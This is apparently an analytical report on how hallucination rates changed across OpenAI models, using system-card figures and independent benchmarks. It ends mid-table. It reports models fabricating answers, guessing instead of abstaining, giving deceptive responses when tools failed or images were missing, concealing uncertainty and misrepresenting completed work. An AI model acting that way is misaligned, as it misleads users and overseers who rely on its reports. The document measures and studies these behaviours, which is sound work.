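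**More claims per answer.** Suppose an older model writes eight claims in a short biography, 5% of them false, and a newer one writes twenty, 3% of them false. The error rate per claim has fallen, but the average biography now contains 0.6 false claims instead of 0.4. If errors occur independently, the share of biographies with at least one false claim rises from 34% to 46%. Whether a given release writes more claims has to be measured. OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT conversations suggest that GPT-5 does not, since both main models made slightly fewer correct claims per response than their predecessors. A particular field could still differ from that average, especially if users there ask for long lists of pupils, influences or drug interactions. Asking both models for the same number of relations would remove the effect, so any remaining difference in false relations would need another explanation.

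**Wider knowledge may make false links more plausible.** A model that recognises ten times as many names can form about a hundred times as many pairs from them. A newer model may recognise a name that its predecessor did not, and supply a link where the predecessor declined to answer. OpenAI makes a related point about Māori: a small model with no knowledge of the language can decline to answer, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is. This point is an argument rather than a measurement, and the Karpathy example shows the mechanism in only one model on one question. Wider knowledge also supplies more true links, so it could raise or lower the overall error rate. A direct test would use real people with no documented connection and first check which of them each model can identify. Some pairs would be recognised by both models and others only by the newer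 one. If the newer model invents links no more often for the second group, wider knowledge is not causing the extra errors.

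## What OpenAI has reported from GPT-4 to GPT-6

OpenAI has published hallucination results since GPT-4 came out in 2023, and most of them show the newer model doing better. Two showed it doing worse. In April 2025, o3 gave false answers about people twice as often as o1, and in November 2025, GPT-5.1 Thinking made somewhat more errors than GPT-5 on prompts that imitate everyday ChatGPT use. The results can't all be compared with each other, because OpenAI has changed the questions, the grader and the fraction it reports several times.

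### GPT-4 and the questions about people

GPT-4's 19-point gain over GPT-3.5 came from internal questions that OpenAI designed to provoke errors. The model had no search tool, and an answer counted as accurate if it agreed with a human's ideal answer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also splits the result into nine categories, including history, science, code and business, and reports significant gains in all nine. A breakdown like this can expose a domain regression in a broad subject but could miss one in a narrow subject, since answers about history as a whole could improve while answers about medieval guilds got worse. The larger gain, 29 points, was for errors about a supplied text, so it has little bearing on what a model invents from memory.

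OpenAI's PersonQA comes closer to measuring false relations. It is a closed-book set of questions about people, with answers that the company can check against public facts. Many facts about a person are relations, such as an employer, a birthplace or a spouse. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) supplies the first two rows of this table:

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
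| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Abstention rate | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Precision | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Guessing rate | 30% | 80% | 75% |

The last three rows can be calculated from the first two if those two are shares of all questions, as on SimpleQA, and every other response was an abstention.

o3 knew more about people than o1 and also invented more. It answered about 92% of the questions, compared with 63% for o1. Of those 29 extra percentage points, 12 were correct answers and 17 were false ones. OpenAI's explanation was similar: o3 made more claims overall, which produced more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones, and the cause needed further research. The company had expected o4-mini to do worse, since smaller models know less about the world.

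On SimpleQA, a test of general knowledge, the same card reports error rates of 44% for o1 and 51% for o3. The error rate therefore rose by about a sixth on general questions but doubled on questions about people. Part of the difference arises because o1 declined roughly 9% of the SimpleQA questions and 37% of the PersonQA questions, which left a successor that rarely abstained much more room to get worse on people. If the same holds elsewhere, greater willingness to answer increases errors most in the subjects where the older model was most cautious.

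### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's hallucination results for GPT-5 do not include PersonQA. The nearest substitute is FActScore's biography prompts. On these and on LongFact's prompts about objects and concepts, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, with and without browsing. This is good evidence that false claims in biographies became rarer after o3, but weaker evidence about obscure people, because the training data contains fewer facts about them.

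GPT-5 also did better on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-4o, but its share of false claims was only 26% smaller. Major errors may have fallen more than minor ones, or the remaining errors may cluster in fewer responses.

A language model with web access graded these conversations. To check it, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. Staff who inspected the disagreements found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The 25% disagreement rate is still about twice the highest claim-level rate in OpenAI's chart, 12.9%, so the absolute rates are uncertain. The comparison between models is more reliable, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on both.

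That condition may fail for invented relations. A grader can refute a wrong birth year with one good web page, but it usually has to infer from a lack of evidence that a friendship between two minor painters is invented, because few sources record that two people never met. A model that invented more friendships but got fewer dates wrong could appear to improve without making fewer false claims. OpenAI's results do not suggest that GPT-5 did this, but a single claim-level rate would not reveal it.

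The size of the improvement also depends on the kind of question. Compared with the fivefold reduction on open-ended prompts, the error rate on SimpleQA's short, hard questions fell only from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking, both without web access. The two models' accuracy differed by only one point, so nearly all of the drop came from gpt-5-thinking declining to answer more often. Similarly, the error rate fell from 52% for GPT-4o to 47% for gpt-5-main.

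One reason may be that OpenAI trained GPT-5 especially for complex, open-ended factual prompts. Another may be that a model can leave out facts it is unsure of in a long answer. A model writing a composer's biography can omit the name of the composer's teacher, but a model asked for that name must answer or decline. Direct questions about obscure relations resemble those in SimpleQA, where the measured gain was smaller.

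The SimpleQA error rate for o3 also differs between cards, at 51% in April 2025 and 46% in August. OpenAI notes that comparison values come from the latest version of each older model and may differ from the values at launch. Comparing gpt-5-thinking's 40% with o3's original 51% gives an improvement of 11 percentage points, almost twice the 6 points in OpenAI's side-by-side comparison.

### Answers when the information is missing

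Models also fabricate when a tool fails or when the user forgets to attach something. OpenAI classes these cases as deception, although many would also count as fabrications. During training, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it could not complete, and rewarded it for admitting this. The company then tested it on similar problems:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
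| Deceptive responses about images that testers had removed | 87% | 9% |
| Appropriate abstentions on AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

AbstentionBench is a public set of questions that have no proper answer because they omit essential information or rest on a false premise. Lower scores are better on the first two tests, and higher scores are better on AbstentionBench.

GPT-5 improved most where the missing item was obvious, such as an absent image. It improved much less on AbstentionBench, where a model has to notice that the question itself is faulty. Asking what year one composer began lessons with another is a faulty question of this kind if the lessons never took place. OpenAI later ran a test similar to the missing-image one on GPT-6 Astra, in which the model needed a search tool that was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times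 as often as Astra. Astra should therefore invent search results less often, but the test does not cover closed-book questions with false premises.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 Instant

The AI news site Aigazine gives the following figures from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card. An AI grader with web access checked responses to thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
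|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The figures in the table can be meaningfully compared only with each other, not with those in the earlier chart. In August 2025 OpenAI reported a claim-level rate of 4.5% and a response-level rate of 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. In the newer results, the same model's claim-level rate is a quarter as high, but its response-level rate is about 50% higher. Different prompts, a different grader or a different way of dividing answers into claims could produce such a change.

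GPT-5.1's response-level rate was about a fifth higher than GPT-5's. Whether chance could explain the rise depends on the number of prompts. With 2,000 separate responses per model, a gap of 1.5 percentage points would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with 5,000 it would be well above it.

Longer answers may have contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports average response lengths on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, of 2,904 characters for GPT-5, 4,222 for GPT-5.1 and 2,645 for GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.1 also wrote longer answers elsewhere, more of its responses would contain an error even if each claim were just as reliable. But the share of incorrect claims also rose, from 1.1% to 1.5%, so length cannot be the whole explanation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Thinking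 also adapted its thinking time more precisely to each question, so some questions may have received less thought than before. The rates alone cannot show whether this raised the error rate.

OpenAI compares its fast Instant models separately. According to a report from The Verge that techyes republished, GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

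Both figures are relative reductions, so they do not show either model's actual rate. Shorter answers are unlikely to explain the drop, at least for health, because GPT-5.5 Instant's HealthBench responses averaged 1,922 characters, compared with 1,724 for GPT-5.3 Instant.

A combined figure for high-stakes prompts does not entirely rule out a rise in false claims in one area. Suppose medicine, law and finance each began with 100 false claims. A 52.5% reduction would bring the total from 300 to about 143. Legal errors could have risen to 110 only if medicine and finance had fallen to about 16 each. A serious increase across a whole area is therefore improbable, but an increase in a small part of one, such as interactions between rarely prescribed drugs, would be much easier to miss.

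### Conversations that users flagged

In the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards, OpenAI's main published hallucination test became a set of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an answer as containing a factual error. OpenAI removes identifying details and has the new model answer. It then reports the share of responses with any factual error, which it calls the response-level hallucination rate, and the share that repeat the error the user flagged.

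In an invented example, a user asks for a short biography of a composer and flags the teacher's name in the response as wrong. The new model names the right teacher but gives the wrong year for a premiere. Its response counts as an error on the first metric but not on the second.

Each conversation is in the set because a model failed on it, so OpenAI expects the error rates to be much higher than in production and warns against reading them as production rates. The rates are more useful for comparing models, though the selection can distort comparisons too.

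Testing models on conversations that older models failed favours newer models. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi worried that the test might be biased against GPT-5.5 if the conversations came from its own failures, but thought it was probably fine. Suppose two models each get 10% of ordinary questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On questions that the older model has already failed, it will probably fail many again, while the newer model will fail about 10%. The newer model would look far more reliable although the two are equally good. The size of this bias depends on how many of the conversations came from the older model in the comparison, and OpenAI describes the source only as "prior models".

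A second distortion is that users can flag only the errors they notice, which affects false relations in particular. Someone who travels to a museum on a day when it is closed will notice that the opening hours were wrong, but a student who reads that one minor philosopher studied under another may never find out that this is false. Flagged conversations therefore probably contain too few plausible fabrications, and a model could do well on them while still inventing many relations.

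OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 in these conversations and reproduced the flagged errors significantly less often. Larger models also tended to do better than smaller ones. The two findings for Sol could mean that new errors replaced some of the old ones, as in this invented example:

| Responses to 100 flagged conversations | Older model | Newer model |
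|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | 50 | 46 |
| Repeats the flagged error | 30 | 15 |
| Only other errors | 20 | 31 |

Here the newer model repeats half as many of the flagged errors and makes slightly fewer errors overall. But the number of responses that contain only errors other than the flagged one rises from 20 to 31. That number must also have risen with GPT-5.6 Sol if its rate of repeated errors fell by more percentage points than its overall error rate. These other errors may not be new, because the older model's responses could have contained them alongside the flagged one.

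OpenAI used a broader set of prompts for a further update in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers new versions of Sol and Luna, the smallest model in the family, for ordinary chats in ChatGPT. The July versions stayed in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. The company compared the August versions with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts
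- conversations that users had flagged
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts

OpenAI used a language model with web access to find errors, and measured both the share of claims that were false and the share of responses with at least one false claim. Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets of prompts. Luna reduced them by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets. Luna was to become the default model for people on the Free and Go plans, so the figure for high-stakes prompts would overstate the improvement for many of them on other factual questions.

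The August result for Sol looks much better than July's "slightly fewer" errors, partly because OpenAI changed the baseline from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster model that the update replaced in ChatGPT. The two results also concern different versions of Sol. They do not show that the August version hallucinated 60% less than the July version.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI went back to testing only on the flagged conversations. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvements were particularly large at very low latency and reasoning settings, so the gain is probably smaller at higher reasoning effort. In the July and September cards, OpenAI does not state how many conversations the test used, who or what graded the answers, or whether the models could search the web. Since web access is unknown,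 the result could reflect better knowledge, better searching or more frequent abstention.

*Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its safety documents, lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, an update to the Luna card on 29 October, and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. A hallucination figure for one of these models therefore needs a date as well as a model name, as with the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

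### Deployment simulation

Benchmarks and flagged conversations both overrepresent difficult questions. Deployment simulation is OpenAI's attempt to estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use before its release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI worked as follows:

1. It sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 evenly, using only those of people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out conversations with images or other media.
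2. It kept each conversation up to the last reply, removed that reply, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
3. A judge model labelled the new replies for various kinds of unwanted behaviour.
4. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer the same conversations again, and compared the two sets of labels.

The fourth step matters because a simulation differs from real use. Comparing simulated replies from Sol with real replies from GPT-5.5 would not show whether a difference came from the model or the simulation. Running both models through the same simulation largely avoids this problem.

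OpenAI found two changes that seemed statistically significant. Sol concealed uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI also mentions "the increases", which it does not consider particularly high-risk because the overall rate of fabricated facts is very low and the judge for this category has lower precision. This wording implies that the estimated rate of fabricated facts rose. thezvi read the same results as modest improvements across the board, which is hard to reconcile with the reference to increases.

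The text does not give the size of the rise, and OpenAI did not consider it significant. The company used Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and counted a change as significant if that probability was below 10%. Such a test can detect a small change in a common behaviour but miss a large change in a rare one. If the two samples were of equal size, a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty could count as significant only if the judge had flagged roughly 500 or more of GPT-5.5's replies. If the judge flagged only 10 of 100,000 replies from the older model, it would have to flag at least 20 from the newer one for the rise to be significant, so a 90% rise would not qualify.

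OpenAI also did not correct for testing many categories at once. With a 10% threshold, about one comparison in ten will look significant even when nothing has changed. The fall in concealed uncertainty could be one of these false positives, so it is weaker evidence than the word "significant" suggests.

The judge's low precision means that many of its flags are false alarms. For example, if only five of one model's 15 flagged replies contain fabricated facts and the next model gets 21 flags, the six extra flags could all be false alarms. Having people check every flagged reply from both models would give better evidence, and this is feasible because the behaviour is so rare. But precision covers only flagged replies, so it doesn't show how many fabrications the judge missed. If the judge missed most of them, the overall rate would look lower than it is.

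Another reason a very low rate of "fabricated facts" can coexist with factual errors in several per cent of responses is that OpenAI's judge checks the model's chain of thought for misaligned behaviour. A reply probably counts as containing "fabricated facts" when the reasoning shows the model making something up. If the model recalls a false link as though it were an ordinary fact, the reasoning may show nothing unusual. The category may therefore miss most of the false links between composers, drugs or books that a user would call fabricated.

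OpenAI measures the simulation's accuracy by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the results with its real replies. For the group of behaviours that includes fabricated facts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 12 times in 100,000 real replies might appear 8 or 18 times in the simulation. Some of these errors were too large for chance to explain. The method also has the new model continue conversations from GPT-5.5, but people might ask a different model different things, which OpenAI acknowledges can make the forecasts less accurate.

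Despite these limits, a simulation has an important advantage over the flagged conversations, because nobody selected its prompts for an older model's failures. Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations but appeared to fabricate more facts in simulated use. OpenAI's measures can therefore give conflicting results for the same release, and these results do not establish whether Sol fabricated more than GPT-5.5. The simulation in the GPT-6 Astra card does not resolve the question, because it covers 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, not ChatGPT conversations.

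### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of 3 September 2026, gives scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark", where lower is better. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for *Fortune* and found that the scores had changed:

| Version of the page (US Eastern Time) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
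|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, by the evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI had published the page shortly after 2 p.m., withdrawn it and put it back online with the new figures. The company told *Fortune* that the withdrawal was unrelated to the benchmark scores. It said that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. It also said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of how the available models perform.

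Noise of a few percentage points would matter little for a score of 60%, but it is as large as Astra's entire rate. The change also made Astra's relative improvement look larger, even though the gap between the two models shrank from 8.0 percentage points to 7.4. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's with the original figures and 79% lower with the temporary ones.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, criticised the system card for offering "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Some AI experts also suspect that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores, and Reuel and Hardy noted that such reruns are quick and help with marketing. The archived pages do not show whether OpenAI did this. It restored the less favourable hallucination figure within about a day, and some of its other revisions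 raised the scores of Anthropic's competing models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

It is also unclear what this benchmark counts as a hallucination. The score appears in the announcement's table of alignment results, among tests of whether a model respects restrictions. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The two are probably the same test, since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%, but OpenAI does not confirm this in the announcement. If so, the score covers errors such as claiming to have a tool that the model lacks, and provides no evidence about how often Astra invents facts about people, drugs or books.

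The brief change to 2% is also hard to interpret without the number of test items. With 500 items, 4.2% and 2% would mean 21 and 10 errors, a difference that could plausibly arise by chance between two runs. With 5,000 items, they would mean 210 and 100 errors, a difference that chance alone would not explain.

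## Independent tests of factual recall across releases

OpenAI has changed its hallucination tests so often that its figures can't show a trend across more than a few releases. Artificial Analysis has given many of the same models one closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, whose first version ran from November 2025 to October 2026. On this test, GPT-5.5 answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5, but it was slightly more likely to guess on questions it couldn't answer. The guessing rate then fell by almost half with GPT-6 Astra.

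### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent running on GPT-5 to write the questions. It turned facts from authoritative publications into questions with short, exact answers, such as a name, date or number. It then rewrote or dropped any that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one document. The team also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to keep the set difficult, so the error rates are much higher than most people would see in ordinary use.

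Some of the questions are about how two things are related. One example in the grading instructions asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in the theory of knowledge (Carl Ginet). Another asks which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case. The correct answer is Faulkner County, and a model that answers "Polk County" has connected a real case to a real but incorrect county.

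The grading rules affect what counts as a hallucination. If a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader marks the question as not attempted. The grader marks a software version of "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is "1.5.0", so a few of the wrong answers are incomplete rather than invented.

Each model takes the test once. Ten repeat runs on a sample of models hardly changed their scores, so random variation between runs matters little. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favor models from the same family.

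### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and a guessing rate of 86%. The guessing rates for the next two models in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Several of the other values are calculated from the published ones. The words in brackets are reasoning-effort settings, and "xhigh" means extra high.

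| Model | Date of result | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | at most 39% | below 65% | below 40% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 49–53% | above 86% | 43–47% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | September 2026 | 4 points below Astra | 92% | about twice Astra's |
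| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | 4 points above Sol | 51% | about half of Sol's |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the guessing rate rose from 81% to 86%, but the error rate fell from 49% to 37% because GPT-5.5 had far fewer questions left to guess on. Over 6,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 3,000 to about 2,200.

The values for GPT-5.1 are limits, not exact figures. According to Artificial Analysis, it was one of only three models with a positive Omniscience Index at launch, behind Claude 4.1 Opus and ahead of Grok 4. A positive index means that a model gave more correct answers than wrong ones. No model got more than 39% right, so GPT-5.1 got less than 40% wrong. GPT-5.1 made considerably fewer errors than GPT-5 on this test, although GPT-5.1 Thinking had made more than GPT-5 on OpenAI's own prompts.

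GPT-5.4's values can be estimated from GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 scores 20 on the index (57% correct minus 37% wrong), 14 points higher than GPT-5.4. Artificial Analysis attributes the gain mostly to knowledge and only slightly to less guessing. An index of about 6 with a guessing rate above 86% requires roughly 50% correct answers and 43–47% wrong ones. The error rate therefore seems to have risen between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, even though accuracy also rose by about ten points or more. This resembles the change from o1 to o3 on questions about people. The comparison is only suggestive, because the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 results may come from different effort settings.

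The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is much larger and better supported, since both ran at maximum effort and Artificial Analysis published their results together. The error rate also fell by about half, whatever the exact accuracy was. For example, if Astra answered 60% correctly and Sol 56%, their error rates were 20% and 40%. Most of the improvement came from Astra declining to answer more often, which did not lower its accuracy.

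It is less clear whether Sol improved on GPT-5.5. Sol's guessing rate was 92%, so it needed an accuracy of about 60% to match GPT-5.5's error rate of 37%. Astra at high effort led the September leaderboard for the test by Jackson and colleagues, with an index of 44. If Astra scored no higher at maximum effort, its accuracy at that setting was at most 63%, Sol's was at most 59%, and Sol's error rate was at least about 38%. Sol would then have given at least as many false answers as GPT-5.5, although OpenAI found slightly fewer factual errors from Sol in its flagged conversations.

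This comparison is less certain because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched its grading model to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, between the GPT-5.5 result and the other two. The switch moved most models by less than a point on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, but this does not show that guessing rates stayed the same. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the guessing rate made up only 4% of the index at the time, so a five-point change in a model's guessing rate would have moved the index by just 0.2 points.

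Some models guess much less often on these questions. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis measured guessing rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A model can also know much less than another and still give fewer false answers. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, but its guessing rate was 26%, so its error rate was about 22%, less than half of GPT-5's.

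Since January 2026 the Intelligence Index has included AA-Omniscience, so it is now a general leaderboard that penalises guessing. Accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the index, and the guessing rate for 5%. If a model that knows 60% of the answers guessed on the rest instead of declining, and got a tenth of those guesses right, it would gain 0.4 index points for accuracy and lose 5 for guessing. This gives developers a reason to reduce guessing, though it is unknown whether it influenced GPT-6 Astra.

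### GPT-6.2 Astra and the new version of the test

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, published in November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, but that was before Artificial Analysis moved to AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October, and it warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong.

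Removing a question that a model answers correctly raises its error rate but not its guessing rate, which excludes correct answers. If a model has 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, removing 40 of the questions it got right raises its error rate from 20% to 33%, while its guessing rate stays at 50%.

New questions can still change the guessing rate. So can corrections, because a flawed reference answer makes a correct response look like a bad guess. The comparison therefore needs both models' rates on v1.1. Higher accuracy could offset even a real rise in guessing, as it did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

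Models do not have to guess on the new questions. Artificial Analysis found a rate of 4% on v1.1 for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort.

### Why GPT-5.5 can guess often and still make fewer false claims

GPT-5.5's guessing rate of 86% is not directly comparable to OpenAI's report that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts. OpenAI tested the fast Instant model, while Artificial Analysis tested the reasoning model at extra-high effort on short questions meant for experts, without the web search that ChatGPT has on by default.

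The figures also measure different quantities. OpenAI's is a relative change between two models, and the outside figure is one model's guessing rate. The same guessing rate can produce very different error rates, depending on how much of the subject the model knows:

| Share of answers the model knows | Guessing rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 2.6% |
| 57% | 86% | 37% |
| 10% | 86% | 77% |

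The middle row is GPT-5.5's actual result. The other two are illustrations that assume it guesses equally readily on every topic. Results for questions about common medicines might be close to the first row, and those for questions about the pupils of minor composers close to the last.

### Results by subject

AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics, so it could in principle show whether a new release got worse in one subject, but the published results by subject mostly compare different companies' models at one time. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was the most reliable model on business questions. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Overall rank did not reliably predict rank in some subjects. For example, Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering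 and mathematics.

Detecting a regression requires the error rates of two GPT releases in the same subject, which the normalised domain scores do not give. The overall error rate can hide a regression in a single topic. If the 42 topics were equally large, the error rate in one of them could rise from 20% to 100% and raise the overall rate by less than two percentage points.

Small samples also limit comparisons between releases. In v1.1 the average topic has about 71 questions. If two releases' results are treated as separate samples with error rates around 35%, a gap of less than about 16 percentage points in one topic could easily be chance. For a whole domain of 500 questions, the threshold is about six points. Anyone can compare releases using the public questions, but the original public set had only 600, or about 14 per topic. Jackson and colleagues warn against relying on it for results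 by domain or topic.

### Earlier GPT versions on three tasks

The evidence of mixed changes is clearer for older GPT models, though it concerns types of task rather than subjects. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023; later extended) compared ten dated versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model had to choose between a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The items came from existing datasets for question answering, dialogue and summarising news articles. A small open model, Mistral-7B, wrote the false answers, and people helped select which ones to use.

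| Family | Question answering and dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Best: June 2023. Worst: November 2023 | Best: January 2024. Worst: June 2023 |
| GPT-4 | Best: January 2024 | Best: November 2023 |
| GPT-4o | Later versions improved | Worst: November 2024 |

The newest GPT-4o version was better at rejecting false answers in two tasks and worse in the third. The last GPT-4 version, from April 2024, did significantly worse than the January version.

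Two-choice questions are easier to score than free writing, but they do not show how often a model would invent the false answer itself. Some declines may also have little to do with knowledge. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 19% on a test of whether a sentence was positive or negative, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues read its outputs on these classification tests and found that it often ignored the required answer format.

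They also ran weekly classification tests in early 2024. In mid-February, OpenAI switched "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one, so developers using that general name got a different model from one day to the next. After the switch, accuracy without worked examples in the prompt fell on three of the five datasets and rose on one.

### Obscure facts and knowledge hidden by abstention

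A model that declines more often can also look as if it knows less. This matters for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which tries to estimate the size of closed models from the number of rare facts they can recall. Li, of the company Pine AI, reasons that a model can work out many things but has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a contest began. Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 201 models.

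Many of the harder questions are about relations. For 345 of them, the model has to identify a computer scientist's main field and name a real paper, system, employer or co-author connected with that person. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not do this reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Li also describes asking GPT-4o in May 2024 about Hackergame, an annual security contest at his university. The model confirmed that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges.

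Li scores only accuracy, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. He therefore treats the estimates for heavily safety-tuned models as lower limits, because refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they told GPT-5-mini to guess, which raised its accuracy by about six points. Some of the extra correct answers may have been luck, but the model clearly still knew some of the facts it had declined to give. A fall in accuracy from one release to the next is therefore weak evidence of lost knowledge unless both models answer nearly every question. Models may also lose knowledge, and Li cites research in which they retained fewer facts after successive stages of fine-tuning.

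The number of rare facts a model knows depends strongly on its size. Among 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no clear improvement in this knowledge over time after accounting for size, although newer small models are much better at reasoning than older ones. If this also holds for OpenAI's models, a small new release could replace a larger old one and beat it on most benchmarks, yet know fewer obscure facts. It would then give more false answers in an obscure field unless it abstained more often.

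When Li had GPT-5 write questions from memory, about 82% fell into the two easiest tiers, regardless of the difficulty he asked for. A test written this way would miss the obscure facts on which a regression is most likely. AA-Omniscience avoids this problem by basing its questions on published sources. Li also found that related models tend to give the same wrong answers about rare facts, so agreement between two GPT releases is weak evidence that a claim is true.

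The probes are poorly suited to finding regressions. To remove ambiguous questions, Li dropped any that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. A real regression can produce the same pattern, so the filter may have removed some of the best evidence of one. He also excluded researchers with common names, because several people can share a name. This makes the answers easier to grade, but it leaves out cases where a model might credit one person with another's work.

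## False relations between real people, works and things

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both include questions about relations, but their published rates combine these with questions about dates and amounts. Of five studies from 2023 to 2026 that tested relations separately on more than one GPT model, two found rises in false relations too large to attribute to chance. One rise, between GPT-3 and its successors on particular Wikidata relations, depends on a strict and incomplete answer key. The other, between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, occurred when the user suggested the false relation in conversations about films. None of the five studies shows false relations becoming more common in ordinary closed-book answers from GPT-5 onwards.

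### False, unrecorded and impossible relations

Researchers test a relation by prompting a model for it, writing the answer as a triple and looking for that triple in a reference source. In *On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, Lo and Lim (2023) took 100 triples from DBpedia, a public database built from Wikipedia, hid one part of each and prompted three OpenAI models to fill the gap. When asked where the film director Tim Burton studied, all three models gave the California Institute of the Arts. Burton did study there, but DBpedia had no such triple, so a program that checked answers against the database would have marked all three models wrong.

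Lo and Lim therefore marked the answers by hand for strict accuracy, which requires DBpedia to contain the same triple in the same words, and for lenient accuracy, which requires only that the answer be true.

| | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
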